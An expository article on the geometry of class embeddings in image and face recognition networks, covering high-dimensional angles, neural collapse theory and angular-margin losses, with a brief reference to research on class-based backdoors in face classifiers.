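# Narrow cones in feature space: why same-class inputs cluster, and what backdoor studies do with it

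## Embeddings, class centres and cones in many dimensions

In a neural network that sorts images into classes, most of the layers turn an image into a fairly short list of numbers, and the last layer uses that list to predict the class. The list can be treated as an arrow from the origin to the point with those coordinates, so it has a length and a direction. In trained classifiers, the arrows for images of one class tend to point in roughly the same direction, so the arrows for each class form a cone. Face recognition networks show the same pattern, with one cone per person.

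Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, trained a classifier on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and limited each feature vector to three numbers, few enough to plot. Digits are easy enough to classify that three numbers still give high accuracy. The vectors form ten cones, one per digit, with their tips at the origin. Dividing each vector by its length moves every point onto the surface of a sphere, where the cones become ten patches.

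Zehavi and colleagues described these cones in order to edit them and build class-based backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden change to a model that causes errors of an attacker's choosing while accuracy on everything else stays high. Some backdoors act only when the input carries a trigger, such as a small pattern pasted onto the image. A class-based backdoor needs no trigger and acts on any natural image of a chosen class, such as one person's face.

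But three dimensions are a poor guide to the networks people use. FaceNet, the face recognition network that the same authors attacked, uses 512 dimensions. Angles behave so differently there that the phrase "narrow cone" gives most readers the wrong picture.

### Embeddings, scores and thresholds

The layers that produce the list of numbers are called the feature extractor, and the list is called the embedding, or feature vector. The version of FaceNet that Zehavi and colleagues used converts a colour photograph of 160 by 160 pixels, which is 76,800 numbers, into an embedding of 512 numbers.

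In an ordinary classifier a final linear layer comes next. It holds one row of weights for each class, the class weight vector, which has as many entries as the embedding. To score a class, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results (often with a constant on top). This sum is the dot product, and it has a geometric reading:

w · x = |w| |x| cos θ

Here |w| and |x| are the lengths of the class weight vector and the embedding, and θ is the angle between them. If we ignore the constants and assume the weight vectors have similar lengths, the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the embedding gets the highest score. Doubling the embedding's length doubles every score without changing their order, so the embedding's direction determines the class.

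The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It does not change linearly with the angle. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 are still about 26 degrees apart, and two with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart.

A class also has a centroid, the average embedding of its inputs, often scaled to length one. This differs from the class weight vector, which is part of the model and is set by training. Anyone with some images of the class can compute the centroid. The two vectors can point in different directions, although training tends to align them.

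All this assumes a list of classes that exists before training. A passport gate has no such list, because the traveller was almost certainly not in the training data. Open-set verification means deciding whether two inputs belong to the same class when that class was absent from training. The system runs both photographs through the same feature extractor, measures how much their embeddings differ in direction, and classifies them as the same person if the difference is below a fixed threshold. FaceNet's last layer is also linear, but it outputs the 512 numbers of the embedding, and none of its rows represents a person.

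The threshold comes from labelled pairs. Zehavi and colleagues used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a test set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, with 3,000 pairs that show the same person and 3,000 that show two different people. They picked the threshold that gave the best accuracy on nine tenths of the pairs, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until each tenth had been used for testing. Their FaceNet compares squared distances between embeddings scaled to length one. This is equivalent to comparing angles, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the embeddings. The squared distance is 2 for perpendicular embeddings and 1 for embeddings 60 degrees apart.

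Verification works to the extent that the embeddings of two photographs of one person form a smaller angle than the embeddings of photographs of two different people. The angle between random directions gives a baseline for how large the second angle should be.

### Random directions in 512 dimensions

If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. That coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages zero. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d, as Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* while deriving a stronger result. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

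For d = 512 this spread is 0.044, or about 2.5 degrees either side of 90, so two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The spread grows only slowly as d falls. For the 384-dimensional text embeddings in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), it is 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees.

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the probability density of the angle θ between two random directions in p dimensions, which is proportional to sin θ raised to the power p − 2. In two dimensions the power is zero, so every angle is equally likely. In three dimensions about 9 per cent of random pairs fall between 85 and 95 degrees. In 512 dimensions, where the power is 510, about 95 per cent do.

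This leaves room for many well-separated directions. At most 512 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in 512 dimensions, but many more fit if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) used a computer search to find 8,000 directions in which every pair has a cosine between −0.1034 and 0.1034, which means an angle between about 84 and 96 degrees. That is more directions than LFW has people, and it is not a proven maximum, since nobody knows the best possible arrangement. Even random directions stay well apart. For 8,000 of them, the limit law that Cai and colleagues derived for the closest pair gives an angle of roughly 76 degrees. The digit classifier has only three dimensions, so its ten digits must share a space that holds at most three mutually perpendicular directions.

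Zehavi and colleagues argue that the classes of a real network do spread out over the many directions available. A face network succeeds on people it wasn't trained on, which they say suggests that the centroids of new people land on the sphere more or less at random. The inference is reasonable, but trained embeddings can be far from random. Luisto computed the cosines between the input embeddings of word fragments in 13 language models and found averages from 0.02 to 0.53, where random directions would average zero. At an average of 0.53, a typical pair of unrelated fragments is about 58 degrees apart. If face embeddings shared a common component of that size, the embeddings of different people would be closer together, leaving far less room for a threshold that separates them.

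Language model researchers also use the term "narrow cone" for this crowding, as *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) does. That cone contains all of a model's embeddings, whatever they represent. In a classifier, each cone contains a single class, and the cones can be narrow even when they are spread out in every direction.

### Why "narrow" misleads

In 512 dimensions, if every photograph of a person has an embedding exactly 30 degrees from that person's centroid, two of those embeddings are typically 41 degrees apart. This is wider than the 10 or 20 degrees one might expect.

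To see why, scale the embeddings to length one and split each into a part along the centroid direction c and a part perpendicular to it. For two photographs at angle t from the centroid,

x = cos t · c + sin t · u

y = cos t · c + sin t · v

where u and v are unit vectors perpendicular to c. They record how each photograph departs from the person's average, through pose or lighting or anything else. The dot product of x and y is the cosine between them, and the terms that mix c with u or v vanish:

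x · y = cos² t + sin² t (u · v)

If the two departures are independent, u and v are random directions in the remaining 511 dimensions, and u · v is close to zero for the reason already given. The departures don't have to be spread evenly over all directions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same result for any independent vectors whose coordinates are independent and average zero. Their dot product grows like the square root of the dimension, while the product of their lengths grows like the dimension, so their cosine shrinks towards zero. The cosine between the two inputs is therefore close to cos² t. When t is 30 degrees, this is 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of 41.4 degrees. The u · v term changes that angle by only about one degree either way for a typical pair.

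| Angle from sample to centroid | Cosine between two samples (cos² t) | Typical angle between two samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.97 | 14° |
| 20° | 0.88 | 28° |
| 30° | 0.75 | 41° |
| 40° | 0.59 | 54° |
| 50° | 0.41 | 66° |
| 60° | 0.25 | 76° |

For small angles, the rule amounts to multiplying the angle by the square root of two. It fails in the three-dimensional digit space, where removing the centroid direction leaves only two dimensions. There u and v are points on a circle, and two samples that are each 30 degrees from the centroid can be anywhere from 0 to 60 degrees apart.

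For photographs of two people whose centroids are perpendicular, every term in the same algebra is close to zero, so the angle between the photographs is near 90 degrees however wide the cones are. At t = 30 degrees, a threshold can be set between 41 and 90 degrees. Even at t = 60 degrees, the idealised angles are 76 degrees for the same person and 90 for different people, each with a spread of two or three degrees, so a threshold between them would sort nearly all pairs correctly. Two cones that wide around perpendicular axes would overlap badly in three dimensions, but in 512 dimensions almost no samples fall in the overlap.

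The assumption that every sample is the same distance from the centroid is more realistic than it looks. Zehavi and colleagues remark that most points in a high-dimensional cone lie near its edge, so one should not expect many angles within a class to be close to zero. By the sine formula, if points evenly fill a cone out to 30 degrees from its axis, 94 per cent of them lie within 29 degrees of the axis in three dimensions, but only about one in seven million does in 512 dimensions. Real classes do not fill their cones evenly, and training pulls samples inward, but there is so much more room near the edge that photographs rarely sit right on the centroid.

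A cone that reaches 30 degrees from its axis contains about 7 per cent of all directions in three dimensions, but less than one part in 10^150 in 512 dimensions. By this measure, the 512-dimensional cone is extremely narrow. A random vector will almost certainly never land in it, so a few hundred photographs whose embeddings all lie within 30 degrees of one direction are very strong evidence of structure, even though any two of the embeddings are 41 degrees apart.

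The rule relies on a questionable assumption of independence, but part of it holds without that assumption. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) measures how well a set of word-vector directions agrees by averaging the cosine over all pairs, and relates that score to the mean direction. For unit vectors, the average cosine to the mean direction equals the length of the mean vector, and the square of that length equals the average pairwise cosine, up to a correction that shrinks as the set grows. So if the samples in a class have an average cosine of 0.87 to their centroid, their average pairwise cosine must be about 0.75, whether or not they are independent.

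When photographs depart from the centroid independently, the angles between individual pairs stay close to the average of 41 degrees. Photographs from a single session share their lighting and background, so they depart from the centroid in similar directions. The angles between them are well below 41 degrees, and other pairs must be further apart to keep the average. The spread around 41 degrees also depends on the number of directions in which a class varies. It grows from about one degree to about five if a person's photographs differ along only 20 directions instead of 511.

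Some published measurements give the angle between a sample and its class centroid, and others give the angle between two samples of the same class. A class reported at 30 degrees by the first measure may be as tight as one reported at 41 degrees by the second.

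## Theory: why softmax training gathers each class around a centre

Training changes a network in small steps that each lower a loss. Most classifiers use the softmax loss, and a short calculation gives the direction in which it moves each embedding.

### The pull and the push

Softmax turns class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For an embedding x and class weight vectors w_1 to w_K, the probability of class k is

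p_k = exp(w_k · x) / [exp(w_1 · x) + … + exp(w_K · x)]

The loss for one input is −log p_a, where a is its correct class. It is zero when p_a is 1 and grows without limit as p_a falls towards zero. Written out, and ignoring any constants added to the scores, it is

loss = −w_a · x + log [exp(w_1 · x) + … + exp(w_K · x)]

The slope of the first term with respect to x is −w_a. The slope of the second is the average of all the weight vectors, each weighted by its probability. Gradient descent goes against the slope, so it moves the embedding in the direction

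(1 − p_a) w_a − Σ p_k w_k

where the sum runs over the rival classes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, call the first part a pull and the second a push. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.7 and two rivals have 0.2 and 0.1. The pull towards the correct weight vector has strength 0.3, and the pushes away from the rivals have strengths 0.2 and 0.1. The pushes always add up to the pull, because the probabilities add up to 1. Once p_a reaches 0.999, the pull is down to 0.001 and the embedding hardly moves.

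Training pulls the features of every input of class a along the same vector, w_a, which is the basic reason the class gathers in one direction.

The weight vectors move too. Over the whole training set, gradient descent moves w_k in the direction

Σ (1 − p_k) x − Σ p_k x

where the first sum runs over the embeddings of class k and the second over those of all other classes. So w_k moves towards the embeddings of its own class, and the inputs that the network is least sure of count most. It moves away from embeddings of other classes to the extent that the network mistakes them for class k. The embeddings and their weight vector approach each other from both ends.

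However, training moves embeddings only indirectly, by changing the weights of the earlier layers. All inputs share these weights, so a change that helps one image also shifts the embeddings of the others.

### A low loss without a tight cluster

The pull towards a class centre explains why same-class embeddings tend to cluster, but it doesn't prove that a trained network has narrow cones, because the loss can get very close to zero while the embeddings of a class remain widely spread.

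The first is length. Yuan, Yang and Zhang (2017), in *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization*, proved that once an input is classified correctly, lengthening its embedding lowers the loss even if its direction stays the same. Take two classes whose weight vectors have length one and point in opposite directions. The loss depends only on |x| cos θ, where |x| is the embedding's length and θ is its angle to the correct weight vector. An embedding of length 5 that points along the weight vector has the same loss as one of length 10 that is 60 degrees off, about 0.00005. The gradient is also close to zero at that point. Yuan and colleagues calculate that with ten classes, weight vectors of length one and the other classes' vectors at least 90 degrees away, an aligned embedding of length 10 already has a probability above 0.999.

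The second reason is that most directions in the embedding don't affect the loss. The pull and the pushes have equal total strength, so x moves by a weighted sum of differences between weight vectors. With ten classes, these differences span at most nine dimensions. If the embedding has 512, images of one class can differ by any amount in the remaining 503 without changing the loss.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) covers an extreme case, in which only the linear classifier is trained and its inputs are fixed. If the classes are linearly separable, gradient descent with small enough steps takes the softmax loss to zero while the weights grow without limit, even though the inputs stay as spread out as they were at the start.

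Full networks show a milder version of this effect. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared two training runs that differed only in momentum, a setting that carries part of each step into the next. The runs reached almost identical training loss, but their embeddings had clearly different geometry.

### What limits on length add

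Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which for plain gradient descent is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. This limits how far training can lower the loss by making the weights larger, so further reductions have to come from improving the angles.

The effect of weight decay depends on which layers it covers. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that when only the final layer has weight decay, training can lower the loss without gathering each class more tightly. Halving the class weight vectors and doubling the embeddings leaves every score unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Repeating this while letting the scores grow takes the loss towards zero, with no tightening of the classes. Applying weight decay to the earlier layers as well prevents this, because long embeddings then increase the penalty.

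Weight decay also shrinks variation in directions that don't affect the loss, since that variation adds length without reducing the loss. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) derives the rate for classes that have dropped out of the training data in networks that learn a sequence of tasks. Once the weight vectors line up with the means of the current classes, gradient updates stay within the space those means span. Outside that space, the average embedding of a dropped class shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it takes about 14,000 steps to halve. Without weight decay, it does not change.

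Normalisation is more direct. If the network scales all embeddings and weight vectors to fixed lengths, the scores depend only on angles, and training can no longer raise them by lengthening the vectors. The margin losses used in face recognition build on this normalisation.

The type of weight decay also matters. Theory predicts an arrangement in which the class weight vectors sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, one input adds (1 − p_a) x to the weight vector of its own class and subtracts p_k x from that of each other class, and these changes cancel. The loss therefore never alters the sum, and only weight decay can shrink it. Zhao and colleagues proved that the sum shrinks exponentially under stochastic gradient descent. The optimisers Adam and AdamW rescale each entry of the gradient separately, so the changes no longer cancel. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling,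 while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. In simplified versions of the two, the sum eventually vanishes with Adam's kind of decay but settles at a nonzero value with AdamW's.

About 3,900 training runs were consistent with this, and no optimiser came close to the predicted arrangement without weight decay. But AdamW still produced clusters. In a small residual network trained on images of clothing, a measure of spread within classes fell by 97.2 per cent from its starting value with AdamW, against 99.3 per cent with stochastic gradient descent. AdamW fell short mainly on the symmetry between classes, which narrow cones don't depend on.

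### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found the predicted arrangement in image classifiers trained well past zero training error and named it neural collapse. They defined it by four properties. Let μ_k be the mean embedding of class k, μ the mean of all embeddings, and K the number of classes.

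1. Within-class spread vanishes (NC1). The covariance matrix Σ_W, which is the average of (x − μ_k)(x − μ_k)ᵀ over all training inputs, goes to zero.
2. The class means form a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF (NC2). The lengths |μ_k − μ| become equal, and the cosine between μ_k − μ and μ_j − μ goes to −1/(K − 1) for every pair of classes.
3. The class weight vectors line up with the class means (NC3). If W is the matrix with rows w_k and M is the matrix with rows μ_k − μ, then W/|W| − M/|M| goes to zero, where |W| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
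4. The classifier picks the nearest class mean (NC4). The class with the largest score w_k · x + b_k, where b_k is a constant, is also the class with the smallest distance |x − μ_k|.

NC1 concerns the width of a cone, and NC2 concerns the spacing between cones. Since embeddings can grow during training, researchers usually judge NC1 by a ratio. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022), a review of the theory, compares the spread within classes with the spread between class means.

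The vectors of a simplex ETF point from the centre to the corners of an equilateral triangle when K = 3, and to the corners of a regular tetrahedron when K = 4.

| Number of classes | Cosine between class means | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 4 | −0.333 | 109.5° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 100 | −0.0101 | 90.6° |
| 1,000 | −0.0010 | 90.06° |

With many classes, the angles between the simplex's vectors are only slightly larger than 90 degrees. Random directions in 512 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, so for several hundred classes the simplex mainly makes the angles between them equal.

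### Free embeddings and the simplex

Most proofs that the optimum has this form use the unconstrained features model, also called the layer-peeled model. It drops every layer except the last and treats each training input's embedding as a variable to optimise directly. The idea is that a large enough network could produce almost any embeddings for its training inputs. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) minimises the softmax loss plus penalties on the squared lengths of the embeddings and weight vectors. Other versions of the model cap those lengths instead.

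The first step is to show that each class shrinks to a point. With the weight vectors held fixed, the softmax loss is a convex function of the embedding, meaning that the loss at the average of several points is no higher than the average of their losses. The squared length is strictly convex, so its value at the average is strictly lower than the average of its values unless the points coincide. If the embeddings of a class differ, replacing them all with their mean therefore lowers the total, so at the minimum they must be identical, which is NC1.

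*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of how the classes are spaced, for the case where each class mean equals its weight vector and all K vectors have length one. The squared length of their sum can't be negative, and it equals K plus the cosines of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. So the cosines add up to at least −K, and their average is at least −1/(K − 1). This limits how far apart the classes can be on average. The loss also contains the exponential of each cosine. Because the exponential curves upwards, raising one pair's cosine above the average increases the loss more than lowering another's by the same amount reduces it. For a given average, the loss is therefore lowest when all the cosines are equal. The simplex has equal cosines at the lowest possible average, so it gives the lowest loss.

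That proof assumes that embeddings and weight vectors coincide. Yang and colleagues instead fixed the weight vectors as a simplex and proved that the best position for every embedding is then along its class's weight vector. When an embedding of class a lies along w_a, all rival classes have the same probability, (1 − p_a)/(K − 1). The rival weight vectors add up to −w_a, so their combined push points along w_a, as the pull does. The total force is (1 − p_a) K/(K − 1) times w_a, so nothing moves the embedding sideways.

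The model has no finite optimum without a penalty or a cap on length. Kothapalli explains that once every input is classified correctly, scaling up the scores drives the loss towards zero. Many arrangements allow this, but gradient descent still seems to favour one of them. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reviews proofs that, with free embeddings and a single weight layer, the collapsed arrangement is the only stable direction, and that training converges to it from certain starting points. So separability alone doesn't force a tight cluster, but gradient descent may still produce one given enough time.

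### Equal classes and long training

The standard proofs assume that every class has the same number of training inputs. When some classes are very rare, their weight vectors can merge, which destroys the simplex.

The theory also describes the end point of training, and a network that stops at zero training error may be far from it. Zero error requires only that the correct class has the highest probability for each input. With ten classes, p_a could be 0.5, with the rest shared among the other nine, and the pull would still be at half strength. Papyan and colleagues' "terminal phase" starts at zero error and continues while the loss falls further. In practice, classes keep some width. The measures of collapse level off at small positive values, as Zhao and colleagues note, partly because training is finite and the learning rate drops along the way.

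### Ten thousand identities in 512 dimensions

A simplex of K vectors needs at least K − 1 dimensions. An embedding of 512 numbers can hold one with up to 513 classes, which is enough for ten digits but not for a face recognition network trained on 10,000 people. The three-dimensional digit classifier of Zehavi and colleagues also has too few dimensions, because ten classes need nine.

Alcala and colleagues describe the best arrangements of d + 2 to 2d classes in d dimensions, for embeddings and weight vectors of fixed length. In these arrangements, no pair is closer than 90 degrees and some pairs are at exactly 90. One example is the coordinate axes and their opposites, which gives 1,024 directions in 512 dimensions. There can be several optimal arrangements. Six classes in four dimensions could form two triangles in perpendicular planes, or a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite vectors.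 Which of these has the lower softmax loss depends on how strongly the network scales its cosines before applying softmax.

With more than 2d classes in d dimensions, some pair of class directions must be less than 90 degrees apart. The general rule doesn't require equal angles, only that the closest pair be as far apart as possible. Gao and colleagues proved that, under suitable settings, gradient descent on free embeddings with weight decay approaches such an arrangement, which they call a Grassmannian frame, as the allowed lengths grow. Each class still collapses to a point on its weight vector, so having too few dimensions changes the spacing of the cones but doesn't affect the argument that they are narrow.

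For 10,000 identities in 512 dimensions, the loss of spacing is small. The Welch bound, which Gao and colleagues use, says that among C unit vectors in d dimensions the largest absolute cosine is at least

√[(C − d) / (d(C − 1))]

Here the bound comes to 0.043, or an angle of 87.5 degrees. The bound treats opposite vectors as if they were close, which a classifier doesn't need to do, so the true maximum angle for a classifier may be slightly higher, though still below 90 degrees. Luisto's set of 8,000 directions shows that arrangements within a few degrees of the limit exist for numbers of this size, but training may not find them. The limit is much lower in the three-dimensional digit space, where the widest arrangement of ten directions leaves the closest pair only about 66 degrees apart.

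When the dimension is fixed and the number of classes grows, the optimal centres spread evenly over the sphere. Gao and colleagues credit this result to Lu and Steinerberger. Zehavi and colleagues made a similar assumption about the face centroids of new people, although the theorem concerns classes in the training data.

### Angles from the mean and from the origin

The angles in neural collapse are all between centred class means, μ_k − μ and μ_j − μ, where μ is the global mean. A cone's angles are measured from the origin, so the two measurements agree only if μ is zero.

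The global mean is zero in the features model with length penalties, but often isn't in real networks. Many networks end their feature extractor with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two vectors without negative entries can't be more than 90 degrees apart, so a simplex around the origin is impossible. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) proves that when free embeddings can't have negative entries, the classes still collapse at the optimum, but their means are perpendicular. Subtracting the global mean from K perpendicular vectors of equal length gives exactly a simplex ETF. With ten classes, the means are 90 degrees apart as seen from the origin and 96.4 degrees apart as seen from their centre.

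A larger offset has a bigger effect. Suppose the centred class means have length r and form a simplex, and the global mean has length g and is perpendicular to all of them. The cosine between two class means as seen from the origin is

[g² − r²/(K − 1)] / (g² + r²)

The table uses ten classes and a sample that departs from its class mean by half of r, at right angles to that mean.

| Length of global mean | Angle between class means, from the origin | Angle from sample to its class mean, from the origin |
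|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4° | 26.6° |
| r/3 | 90.0° | 25.4° |
| r | 63.6° | 19.5° |
| 2r | 38.9° | 12.6° |

Every row has the same distances between samples and class means and the same centred geometry, yet the cones in the last row look less than half as wide as those in the first. A classifier with bias terms can cancel the offset, because adding one fixed vector to every embedding changes each class's score by a fixed amount, but a verification system that compares angles from the origin has no such correction. A narrow cone is therefore weak evidence of a tight class unless the angle between different classes is also known.

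### Proofs for whole networks

Treating embeddings as free variables leaves out the data and nearly all of the network. For instance, a network with a single hidden layer may be unable to map every image of a class to the same point, whatever its weights. Since 2024, several papers have proved collapse for complete networks.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) covers the architectures closest to practice, residual networks (ResNets) and transformers. Both build up an embedding in blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. The paper proves that with balanced classes, weight decay and a normalisation step after the blocks, every global optimum is approximately collapsed, and the distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of blocks. The result holds for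 both softmax loss and squared error.

The proof shows that deep residual networks can place embeddings with almost no weight penalty. To multiply a number by e^a using L blocks, each block can multiply it by 1 + a/L. The penalty on the squared weights is then L × (a/L)² = a²/L, which goes to zero as L grows. The same method can move each training input along a smooth path to any chosen position. With enough blocks, the earlier layers add almost nothing to the penalty, so the problem reduces to the features model with embeddings of fixed length.

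This works at constant weight decay if each block has one linear layer. With two, the more common design, the penalty no longer vanishes, and the theorem needs weight decay in the earlier layers to weaken as depth increases. If weight decay stays constant, the optimum is not collapsed for some datasets. Collapse is also not expected when a language model learns to predict the next word, because the same text can have many continuations. In experiments with 2 to 34 blocks on digits, small photographs and film reviews, Súkeník and colleagues found that collapse became stronger with depth, as predicted.

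For image networks, the theorem requires almost nothing of the training inputs except that they be distinct. It would hold even if the labels were random, because the construction moves the training inputs one at a time. It therefore can't explain why a new photograph of a known person lands near the old ones, let alone why photographs of someone not in the training data cluster.

It also describes the best possible weights without showing that training finds them. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, gave the first proof that gradient descent on a complete network reaches NC1. Their conditions are stricter: squared error, weight decay, smooth activation functions, at least two linear layers at the end, and a first layer with at least as many units as there are training inputs (60,000 for the full MNIST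 training set). If the outputs are nearly right, embeddings of one class can differ only in directions that the last layer ignores. Weight decay balances neighbouring linear layers, so the second-last layer produces almost nothing in those directions and the leftover spread disappears. Proving that the class means are also perpendicular and the weight vectors aligned requires many linear layers and a solution that is either close to the global optimum or stable at a high learning rate. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves NC1 for a three-layer network, again with squared error.

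With the softmax loss, extra linear layers can favour other arrangements over the simplex. Garrod and colleagues studied free embeddings followed by several weight matrices, without weight decay. With three or more matrices and at least four classes, or two matrices and at least six classes, the simplex is still a local optimum but no longer the best one. This is because a product of matrices keeps more of its size when each matrix concentrates on a few directions. For example, with ten classes and four matrices, class means spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, give scores about 20 times as large as the simplex does for the same total weight. The gap between the correct class and its nearest rival is about 12 times smaller relative to the size of the scores, but the scores are so much larger that the circle still has the larger absolute gap. Squared error rules this out when the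 fit is close, because a close fit requires a separate output direction for each class, whereas the softmax loss only requires the correct score to be highest.

Even on the circle, each class sits at a single point, so again only the spacing between classes gets worse. Garrod and colleagues also proved that random starting weights in very wide networks steer early training towards the simplex, which may be why such low-dimensional arrangements are rare in practice. Súkeník and colleagues report that residual connections remove the problem at the optimum, because the extra layers can pass the embedding through unchanged.

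## Theory: how angular margins narrow the cones

Softmax training barely moves an embedding once the correct class has nearly all the probability, even if the embedding is still far from its class weight vector. This does little harm in a classifier with a fixed list of classes, but it matters more in open-set verification, where wide cones leave less room for a threshold. The usual remedy in face recognition is an angular margin, a penalty that makes the training criterion for the correct class harder to meet. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that most of the best current results come from losses of this kind.

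### Taking length out of the score

The score of class k is |w_k| |x| cos θ_k, so a network can lower the loss by lengthening x instead of improving the angle θ_k. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *CosFace* that this happens most with easy images, whose embeddings grow much longer than those of hard images.

The fix is to divide every weight vector and every embedding by its length, drop the constants, and multiply the resulting cosines by a fixed number s. The score becomes s cos θ_k, and the probability of the correct class a is

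p_a = exp(s cos θ_a) / [exp(s cos θ_a) + Σ exp(s cos θ_k)]

where the sum runs over the rival classes. Training now uses the same measure as verification, which was the aim of two early versions of this idea, by Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017), in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, and in *NormFace* (2017).

Without the factor s, the scores would all lie between −1 and 1, too narrow a range for softmax to give a high probability when there are many classes. With 10,000 classes, an embedding exactly on its own class's weight vector and at 90 degrees to all the others would get a probability of 0.00027. Its loss would be 8.2, hardly better than the 9.2 of a random guess. Wang and colleagues derived the smallest s that allows a chosen probability at the class centre. For a probability of 99 per cent with 10,000 classes, it is 13.8.

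They set s to 64, far above that minimum, but a large s causes a different problem. *AdaCos* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) shows that it gives embeddings a high probability of belonging to their class even when they are nearly perpendicular to that class's weight vector. With s = 64 and 10,000 classes, the probability reaches one half at 82 degrees. The AdaCos loss has no margin and chooses s so that the probability is about one half at 45 degrees, which for 10,000 classes means s = 13. Even an embedding that points exactly along its weight vector then reaches only 98 per cent. Lowering s and adding a margin have similar effects, since with either change the loss keeps pulling embeddings toward their weight vector at smaller angles.

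### Multiplied, subtracted and added margins

The three best-known margin losses change only the score of the correct class, leaving the scores of the other classes at s cos θ_k. The margin m applies only during training.

| Loss | Score of the correct class | Where class 1 ends, against class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | s cos(mθ) | mθ₁ = θ₂ |
| CosFace | s (cos θ − m) | cos θ₁ − m = cos θ₂ |
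| ArcFace | s cos(θ + m) | θ₁ + m = θ₂ |

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, took the multiplied angle from an earlier loss, L-Softmax, and added normalised weight vectors. They kept the embedding's own length in place of s. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced the added angle and put all three margins into one formula for the correct score:

s [cos(m₁θ + m₂) − m₃]

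Setting m₁ = 1 and m₂ = m₃ = 0 gives the normalised softmax loss with no margin. When Deng and colleagues used one margin at a time on a training set of about 10,000 people, the best values were 1.35 for m₁, 0.5 radians (28.6 degrees) for m₂ and 0.35 for m₃.

Each margin leaves an empty band between neighbouring classes. If two class weight vectors are φ degrees apart and an embedding lies on the arc between them, its angles to the two vectors satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = φ. Under ArcFace, each class ends at an angle of (φ − m)/2 from its own vector, so the band is m wide for any φ. Under SphereFace, each class ends at φ/(m + 1), which leaves a band of φ(m − 1)/(m + 1), proportional to φ. CosFace applies the margin to the cosine, which changes slowly at small angles and quickly near 90 degrees. Its band is 2 arcsin[m / (2 sin(φ/2))] wide and widens as the two vectors approach each other.

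| Angle between the weight vectors | SphereFace, m = 1.35 | CosFace, m = 0.35 | ArcFace, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 13.4° | 28.7° | 28.6° |
| 75° | 11.2° | 33.4° | 28.6° |
| 60° | 8.9° | 41.0° | 28.6° |

Wang and colleagues criticise SphereFace because people who look alike, whose weight vectors are close together, get the narrowest band. CosFace's band is too wide for such people. When two weight vectors are less than about 49 degrees apart, even an embedding exactly on its own vector doesn't meet the condition. ArcFace's band is constant except near the ends of the range, as Zheng (2025) notes in *ExpFace*. But most face classes are close to perpendicular, and there CosFace and ArcFace leave almost exactly the same band, so the difference in geometry is a weak reason to expect one to perform better than the other.

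*Unifying Margin-Based Softmax Losses in Face Recognition* (Zhang, Herdade and colleagues, 2023) compared margin-based losses using the same network and data for each. After long training, the network identified the right person among a million distractors 98.80 per cent of the time with ArcFace and 98.91 per cent with CosFace.

SphereFace was harder to train. The cosine of mθ starts to rise again once θ passes 180/m degrees, which is 45 degrees for m = 4, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with a function that keeps falling. At 90 degrees, where training starts, that function equals −3, while the plain cosine is 0. This makes the loss very large at first, so they blended in the ordinary softmax score to keep training stable. Deng and colleagues thought the softmax score ended up dominating. *SphereFace Revived* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) later proposed more stable versions.

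### What a margin of half a radian does

Take s = 64, 10,000 identities, and an embedding at 90 degrees to every rival weight vector. Each rival then adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, so the rivals add up to 9,999. For the correct class to have a probability of 99 per cent, its term must be 99 times as large:

64 cos θ = log(99 × 9,999) = 13.8

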